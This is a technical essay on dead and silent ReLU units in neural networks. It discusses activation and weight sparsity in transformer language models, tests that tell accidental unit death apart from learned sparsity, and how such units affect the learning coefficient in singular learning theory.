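*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether a language model benefits from leaving units unused. Its main model has 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 gated ReLU units in each layer. An average token activated 911 of them. When the model was trained with an L1 penalty on total activation, the number fell to 29.

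The penalty also left more than 30% of the units dead, most of them within the first 1,000 steps. A unit counted as dead at a given step if it did not fire on any of that step's roughly one million tokens, so the count may include units that fire very rarely. To revive the dead units, Cetin and colleagues mixed a little random noise into those units' gate weights after every step.

| Training | Active units per token | Cross-entropy | Task accuracy |
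|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| L1 penalty | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |
| L1 penalty with revival | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% |

Revival reactivated nearly all the dead units and changed almost nothing else. The model evidently did not need the extra units, but it did not benefit from their inactivity either, so their death looks like a by-product of early training under the penalty.

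The sparse firing itself looks more useful. Parts of web addresses, after which the next token is easy to predict, activated the fewest units, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most. Even under the strongest penalty, when the average token activated less than one unit per layer, a few tokens still activated several hundred. The penalty applies to every activation, so training concentrates activations where they reduce the loss most.

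### Connections cut on purpose

Researchers can also impose sparsity on the weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They wanted each unit to have so few connections that a person could trace what it does.

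For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers searched weight-sparse transformers for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One circuit determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another registers its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights make sense even individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

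With the total number of parameters fixed, fewer nonzero weights meant a higher loss, and Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. The researchers therefore impose the sparsity for their own purposes, not to lower the loss, and training determines only which weights remain nonzero.

Zero weights do not flatten the loss the way dead units do. If a live unit has a zero weight on one input, changing that weight to 0.1 alters the output. The weight must stay near zero just as precisely as another must stay near 2, so λ does not fall. It falls only if the zero weights are held fixed and no longer count as parameters. The unit in the opening table then has three incoming weights, a bias and one outgoing weight. One direction among these five parameters is a rescaling, which leaves four constrained directions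 and a contribution of 2 to λ.

Many units also died in these models. To limit this, Gao and colleagues guaranteed each unit at least four nonzero weights, which raised the loss. They suspect that the rule keeps some irrelevant units alive. But the total number of nonzero weights was fixed, so reserving four for a useless unit left four fewer for the others. The loss may have risen for that reason, rather than because the network benefits from the unit being silent.

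### What "deliberate" can mean

A network's sparsity can be called deliberate only in the sense that training selected it. In practice, a unit's inactivity counts as selected if it recurs across random seeds and if forcing the unit to be active raises the loss.

Recurrence across training runs has to be defined by a unit's role, because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Unit 17 in one run may correspond to unit 402 in another, or to several units that together serve the same function. One can check whether each run produces a unit that fires only on French, or whether each leaves about the same number of units unused.

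Recurrence alone is little evidence that sparsity is useful, because side effects of training can also recur. Li and colleagues' networks fired sparsely even on random data, and too high a learning rate may kill a similar share of units in every run.

Forcing a unit to be active can also mislead if the other weights stay fixed. Suppose a network fits its targets perfectly and a dead unit has an outgoing weight of 0.5. Making the unit output 1 on every input raises the average squared error by 0.25, regardless of why the unit died. A fair comparison trains the network further with the unit active. If the loss returns to its old level or falls below it, the unit did not have to be inactive for the network to perform as well as it did. The revived units in Cetin and colleagues' model fail the criterion for this reason.

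Forcing a unit that detects a rare feature to fire more often means making it fire on inputs where it is normally off. If a French detector must also fire on English text, the next layer can no longer use its output to distinguish the two languages. With further training, another unit may learn to detect French, so the loss may recover in a network with many spare units even though the original unit's silence was useful.

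The answer also depends on which loss one measures. Under an L1 penalty, extra activity can raise the training objective without changing the prediction error. In that case, training favored inactivity because of the penalty, even though inactivity did not improve the predictions.

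## Tests that separate accidental silence from learned sparsity

The learning coefficient λ does not depend on how a network's units died, so it can't show whether a unit fell silent by accident or because the task did not need it. Telling these cases apart requires intervening on the network, testing it on new inputs, or examining its training records.

Three invented units illustrate what each test can do. They all belong to classifiers with ten inputs, one hidden layer and one output.

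- The overshot unit was useful early in training. At step 300, one large update pushed its bias so low that no training input has activated it since.
- The surplus unit belongs to a network with more units than the task needs. It never did much, and its weights shrank under weight decay until, around step 20,000, a small fluctuation switched it off for good.
- The rare-feature unit is the detector from the previous section. It fires on one input in 10,000 and lowers the loss on those inputs from 6.9 to 0.1.

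The overshot and surplus units add nothing to λ, and the rare-feature unit adds 5.5. But a sampling estimate of each unit's contribution can be close to zero for all three.

### Removing the unit

The simplest test is to delete the unit and measure the loss. Deleting the overshot unit or the surplus unit changes no output on the training data. Deleting the rare-feature unit barely changes the average loss, so one also has to measure the loss on individual inputs.

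The other weights have adapted to the unit's presence, so a fairer test is to refit them after deleting it. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) indicate how much refitting matters in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*. They trained student networks of various widths to copy a fixed teacher network, so they knew how many units the task required. They then ranked directions in weight space by how much each affects the output, and counted how many of the top ones they had to keep to reach a given error.

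Each unit added to the student had 21 parameters. It added 10.8 directions to the count while the student was narrower than the teacher, but only 1.7 once the student was wider. Yet when Matveev and colleagues deleted weights or whole units without retraining, the number of parameters they had to keep still grew with width. The wide students had spare capacity, but it was spread over many units. Refitting the output weights after the deletions closed much of the gap between the two counts.

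A network can therefore have plenty of spare capacity and no silent units. Weight decay might have concentrated the spare capacity in fewer units, but these students were trained without it.

### Looking for inputs that activate the unit

If a unit stays off on N independent inputs, we can be about 95% confident that its firing rate is below 3/N. If a feature appears in 1 of every 10,000 inputs, a random sample of 10,000 would miss it 37% of the time, and a sample of 30,000 would miss it 5% of the time. For much rarer features, collecting particular kinds of input, such as French text or computer code, is more efficient than drawing a larger random sample.

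In the first hidden layer, one can sometimes determine without data whether any permitted input can activate a unit. If every input lies between −1 and 1, the highest possible pre-activation is the bias plus the sum of the absolute incoming weights. With ten weights of 0.3 and a bias of −4, this maximum is −1, so no permitted input can activate the unit. With a bias of −2, the maximum is 1, but only inputs near one corner of the permitted region come close to it, and the data may contain none. In later layers, one can search for an activating input by gradient ascent, though a failed search is only weak evidence that none exists.

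Finding an input that activates the unit doesn't show that its sparsity was learned, because an overshot unit may also fire on unusual data. The unit must also improve the output when it fires, as the rare-feature unit does. The overshot unit's outgoing weight is left over from step 300, or has shrunk since, so there is little reason to expect it to help on data the network has never seen.

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar problem with weights that don't affect the network's outputs on the training data but might affect them on other data. They argue that weight decay pushes such weights towards zero, so a regularised network tends to respond little to signals it never received in training. By the same argument, a surplus unit with tiny weights would do little even if new data activated it.

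Whole groups of units can look dead because the test data doesn't activate them. Shirodkar gives the example of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. An expert can be inactive on one body of text and active on another.

### Reviving the unit and training again

This test uses two copies of the trained network, one with the silent unit recycled. Both copies train on the original task for the same number of steps. The unchanged copy serves as a control because extra training alone might lower the loss.

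If the revived copy ends with a clearly lower loss than the unrevived one, the network was short of units and the silence raised the loss, which is strong evidence against calling the unit surplus. If the losses are equal, the task did not need another unit, but the original death may still have been an accident. The learning rate can also affect the result, because at the end of training it may be too low for a revived unit to learn anything, and raising it may kill more units.

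The choice of revival method could provide extra information. *Synaptic Stripping* removes a dead unit's negative incoming weights over several epochs until the unit fires again. The unit keeps its positive weights, and so keeps part of what it had learned. If an overshot unit revived this way helped the network much sooner than one given fresh weights, it probably had a useful role when it died. Nobody seems to have used the method for this purpose.

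Reinitializing the rare-feature unit destroys a working detector. The loss on inputs containing the feature rises immediately and falls again only if the network relearns the feature. With batches of 100 examples, the feature appears about once every 100 steps, so recovery could take longer than a short test runs.

### Changing the seed, the learning rate and the width

If large steps kill units, a lower learning rate should leave fewer dead. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues credit Evci (2018) with connecting the rate at which units die to the learning rate and basing a pruning method on it. But a lower learning rate can also lead training to a different solution that uses more units, so finding fewer dead units would fit both accidental silence and learned sparsity.

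Comparing networks of different widths gives a clearer test. Suppose a task needs 60 units and training silences the rest. A network with 100 hidden units should then lose 40, and one with 200 should lose 140. If accidents kill 40% of units at any width, the losses should be 40 and 80. In the image classifiers that Dufort-Labbé and colleagues studied, wider networks lost a larger share of their units but also kept more active ones. This fits neither pattern exactly, and both causes may have contributed.

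Comparing seeds helps most with the rare-feature unit, because most runs should produce some unit that responds to the same feature.

Whether surplus units fall silent can also depend on the optimiser, even when the task is the same. Shirodkar trained a student with 64 hidden units to copy a teacher with four. With weight decay and noise-free targets, ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and its variant AdamW all drove spare units to zero, while RMSProp spread the computation over many units and left none at zero. When Shirodkar added even a little noise to the targets, the spare units under AdamW fitted the noise and stayed in use.

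### Dating the death

With plain gradient descent, a dead unit's weights stop changing. If the unit stayed dead, the earliest saved checkpoint where its weights match their final values therefore shows when it died. If weight decay shrinks all the unit's weights by the same proportion, their direction stays fixed and can be compared instead.

The size of a unit's weights when it died is another clue. Suppose weight decay removes 0.01% of each weight per step, the unit died 50,000 steps before the end, and its incoming weights have a final length of 0.01. Decay has shrunk them by a factor of about 150, so their length at death was about 1.5. A length that large would fit a unit killed by an overshooting step better than one that faded away. This isn't conclusive, because a large step can also kill a surplus unit whose weights are still large.

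Timing can also suggest a cause. *Synaptic Stripping* describes units that large updates kill early in training and that stay dead. Shirodkar found a later change in a network that learned modular arithmetic, where the number of collapsed directions in one layer grew from 188 to 562 as the network moved from memorising its examples to solving new ones. But the timings can overlap, because a strong penalty on activity can leave many units dead within the first 1,000 steps, as it did in the language model of Cetin and colleagues.

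A fall in the loss when a neuron dies does not show that the death was useful. In the earlier two-example network, the step that killed the only unit also cut the loss by four fifths.

The most direct test is to restore the weights and optimiser state from just before step 300, halve the update at that step, and continue with the same data in the same order. If the unit survives, the size of the update was decisive. Repeating the restart with 20 different data orders shows how much the death depended on chance. If the unit dies in only one of the 20 runs, its death was probably an accident, but if it dies in 19, it would probably have gone silent anyway. Comparing the final losses of the runs in which it lived and died then shows whether its death mattered.

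### Estimating λ without the silent units

Deleting a unit that is dead by a clear margin leaves the exact λ unchanged, regardless of why the unit died. If the estimated λ changes, either the unit was live or the sampler was reactivating it. Comparing estimates before and after deletion is therefore better for finding units that only look dead than for explaining why units died.

Wang and colleagues provide two refinements of the LLC that could help. The weight-refined LLC measures the volume of low-loss settings for a chosen group of weights, with the sampler moving only those weights and holding the rest of the network fixed. The data-refined LLC computes the loss on a distribution other than the training data. The two refinements can be combined.

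In a small transformer, Wang and colleagues found two attention heads with nearly identical weight-refined estimates at the end of training. Both were induction heads, which continue a pattern that has appeared earlier in the text. When they measured the loss only on computer code, one head's estimate was clearly higher than the other's. Switching that head off also did the most harm in passages with punctuation and special characters, as one would expect if it had partly specialised in code.

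The rare-feature unit should respond the same way. On ordinary data, with a pull of γ = 100 and the other sampler settings used earlier, its outgoing weight contributes about 0.002 to the estimate. When every input contains the feature, the contribution rises to 0.49. A dead unit's outgoing weight contributes nothing on either dataset unless the new data activates the unit.

This application is untested because the transformer had no feed-forward blocks, and therefore no ReLU units. Wang and colleagues also warn that they cannot guarantee that their estimates are accurate, though they have reason to think the estimates rank components correctly. The method assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss. This assumption is even less likely to hold on data chosen for one feature, because training balanced that feature against everything else.

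Sampling-based estimates may be able to detect a dead block, but not yet a single dead unit. Shirodkar restricted the sampler to the feed-forward block of small transformers trained on modular addition with seven optimisers. Under one of these, a modified version of Adam, weight decay had shrunk the scale of the block's input almost to zero, so the block received practically the same input for every token. The estimate for that block was about 0.4, compared with 17 to 756 for the other optimisers. When Shirodkar restricted the sampler to one dead unit in another network, the estimates were negative, and changing the settings did not fix this.

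### The three units compared

The table shows the results one would expect for each unit.

| Test | Overshot unit | Surplus unit | Rare-feature unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | No change on the training data | No change on the training data | Large rise in loss on rare inputs |
| Try rare inputs | Stays off | Stays off | Fires and improves the output |
| Try inputs of a new kind | May fire, with no clear benefit | May fire, with little effect | Fires if the feature is present |
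| Give it fresh weights and retrain | Loss falls only if the network is short of units | No lasting gain | Loss on rare inputs rises, then may recover |
| Lower the learning rate | Often survives | Often dies anyway | Similar detector usually appears |
| Date its death | Sudden, at a large step | Gradual, as its weights shrink | No death to date |
| Delete it and estimate λ again | No real change | No real change | Tiny fall on ordinary data, clear fall on data rich in the feature |

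The rare-feature unit is the easiest to identify, given enough inputs that contain its feature. The overshot and surplus units are the hardest pair to separate. If the overshot unit's network had spare units, another unit could take over its function, and the network could end up with the same weights as the surplus unit's network. No test on the final networks, including retraining, could then tell the two cases apart, because they would differ only in training history.

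In that case, a unit can be both overshot and surplus, because "overshot" describes how it died and "surplus" means that the task can do without it. The distinction matters in practice only if the network is short of units, and then reviving the unit should lower the loss.

### Three sources of degeneracy

Bushnaq and colleagues look for degeneracy in a network's activations and gradients instead of sampling its weights. They describe three sources of it:

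- The activations in a layer are linearly dependent. If one unit's output always equals the sum of two others, for example, the next layer can get the same signal from different combinations of weights.
- The gradients that reach a layer are linearly dependent, so some changes to its incoming weights cancel out in the output.
- Two ReLU units are on and off for exactly the same inputs. Between them they act like a small linear network, and one can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights.

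A dead unit trivially meets all three conditions. Its activation is always zero, which frees its outgoing weights, and the gradient with respect to its pre-activation is always zero, which frees its incoming weights and bias. For a unit with ten inputs and one output, this frees all 12 parameters, consistent with the unit contributing zero to λ. Any two dead units are also off for the same inputs, but this adds no further freedom, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn against counting the same freedom twice.

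Live units can meet the same conditions, so a high level of degeneracy does not by itself show that units are silent. It also doesn't show why a unit died, because a unit killed by an overshooting update and a unit silenced because it was surplus both have zero activations and zero gradients.

Bushnaq and colleagues also propose two changes to the LLC. The first is to replace the ordinary loss with a behavioural loss, which measures how far a changed network's outputs are from the original's. The original network is always at a minimum of this loss, even if its training was incomplete. The second is to measure the exponent at a chosen tolerance instead of letting the tolerance shrink to zero.

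The tolerance can change the answer considerably. In one of their examples, a single weight w has the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. With c = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where the loss is 0.0002. The exponent is about 1/4 at tolerances well above that loss, where the quartic term dominates, and 1/2 at tolerances well below it.

They acknowledge that how to choose the tolerance is an open problem. One of their suggestions is to use the variation between networks trained with different seeds, but that could be too coarse for rare features. If the loss typically varies by 0.001 between seeds, the rare-feature unit, whose removal raises the loss by 0.0007 on average, would count as noise.

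### Dead directions are not dead units

In Shirodkar's *Dead Directions* (2026), a "dead direction" is a direction in weight space along which the Fisher information falls to zero as the weights approach a perfect solution. The speed of the fall gives the direction's order k, and the loss gap K along that direction grows like the distance to the power 2k. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) states that the term is unrelated to dead ReLU units.

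A network can have dead directions without any dead units. Shirodkar trained linear networks, which have no activation function, until one component of their output collapsed to zero. A five-layer network then had a dead direction of order 5. Conversely, an overshot unit with large weights is dead but has no finite order, because Shirodkar's scan along its weights stays flat.

The closest match to a dead unit is a unit whose weights have all shrunk to zero, which Shirodkar calls a node-death. A surplus unit under weight decay can end up this way, but so can an overshot unit if training continues long enough. For a ReLU unit, the scan gives order 2 only if the movement makes the unit fire on some inputs. Otherwise the scan is flat.

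Flat scans are ambiguous too, so Shirodkar also compares the strength of the response with that of an ordinary live direction. This separates node-deaths from some symmetries that look similar in a scan. For example, certain rotations of an attention head's weights leave its output unchanged. A scan along such a rotation rises at the same rate as one along a node-death of order 2, but in one vision model the response to the rotation was about a million times weaker than the response along a live direction.

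Shirodkar and Narayanan count dead directions from the spectrum of a layer's gradients. In deep linear networks, one of their measures should fall k times as fast with k dead directions as with one. For two, three and four dead directions, the observed ratios were 2.0, 3.1 and 4.0, which is good evidence that the method counts correctly in that setting. However, they created all the dead directions by choosing targets that did not need them, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can recognise directions that died by accident.

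They also acknowledge that a high correlation on one of their benchmarks is weak evidence for a method. Across 14 small linear models with known λ, their measures had rank correlations with λ of up to 0.98 in absolute value, but multiplying the width of the hidden layer by the rank of the target gave 0.99.

### What a low λ records

One view is that dead units are no problem for λ, because a lower λ correctly reflects that the network uses fewer units. Shirodkar's measurements partly support this view. Among seven networks trained on the same arithmetic task, the five with 17 to 106 dead units had λ estimates of about 100 to 151, and the two with 508 and 721 had estimates of 77 and 42. But dead units made up at most 4.4% of the total, so they probably explain only part of the difference. Within a single training run, the number of dead units and the λ estimate moved in opposite directions.

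Estimates of λ may mostly reflect the choice of optimiser and reveal little about the computation. In Shirodkar's modular-addition experiment, all seven optimisers produced networks with at least 98% validation accuracy, but the estimates for the feed-forward block ranged from 0.4 to 756. The task alone therefore does not determine the estimates. They could still be informative, because the networks may have solved the task in different ways.

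Joar Skalse makes a related but narrower criticism in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Skalse lists parts of a network that are unused on the training data among the sources of flat directions, alongside rescaling and other symmetries. The main objection is that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function, as Lau and colleagues' lookup-table example also showed. In Skalse's example, a model that learns polynomials has more free directions around a complicated solution than around a simple one.

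Skalse's criticism concerns generalisation and does not claim that low values of λ are accidents of training. In the discussion below the essay, Skalse agrees that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but objects that the theory does not explain why, because it leaves out how the parameters map to functions.

Murfet replies that λ was meant to measure the information needed to refine nearly correct weights within a particular model, not complexity in an absolute sense. Murfet also accepts that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well, and thinks it is currently useful for studying phase transitions and emerging structure. Accidental neuron deaths complicate that use because they can lower λ without any new structure forming in the network.

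Murfet's distinction in the AXRP interview between "boring" and "interesting" flat directions doesn't clearly classify dead units. Unlike rescaling, dead units occur only at some settings of the weights, which seems to be one mark of the interesting kind. The other is Murfet's reason for caring about that kind, which is that it reflects different ways of modelling the data. A surplus unit might do so, if its silence is part of a simpler solution. An overshot unit has only the first mark, because its silence reflects nothing about the solution, so it doesn't fit comfortably into either group.

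Bushnaq and colleagues propose removing degeneracy before trying to interpret a network. They argue that parameters with no effect on the output obscure the structure of the computation. Their method, the Interaction Basis, rewrites each layer's activations in new coordinates that remove the degeneracy from dependent activations and gradients. If a unit is certainly dead, deleting it is enough and does not change the training loss. If a unit is dormant, the choice of tolerance determines whether one removes a unit that contributes nothing useful or one that detects a rare feature.

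Deleting dead units leaves λ unchanged, so any effect of an accident on λ remains. In the earlier example with 60 live and 40 dead units, λ is 330.5 both before and after deletion. The full network has 1,201 parameters, and a regular model of that size would have λ = 600.5, which is 270 higher. Deletion leaves 721 parameters, which lowers the regular value to 360.5 and the gap to 30. Dead units accounted for 240 of the original gap, and the remaining 30 comes from rescaling the live units. This calculation separates the degeneracy of dead units from that of live ones, but the 240 would be the same whether the 40 units were overshot or surplus.
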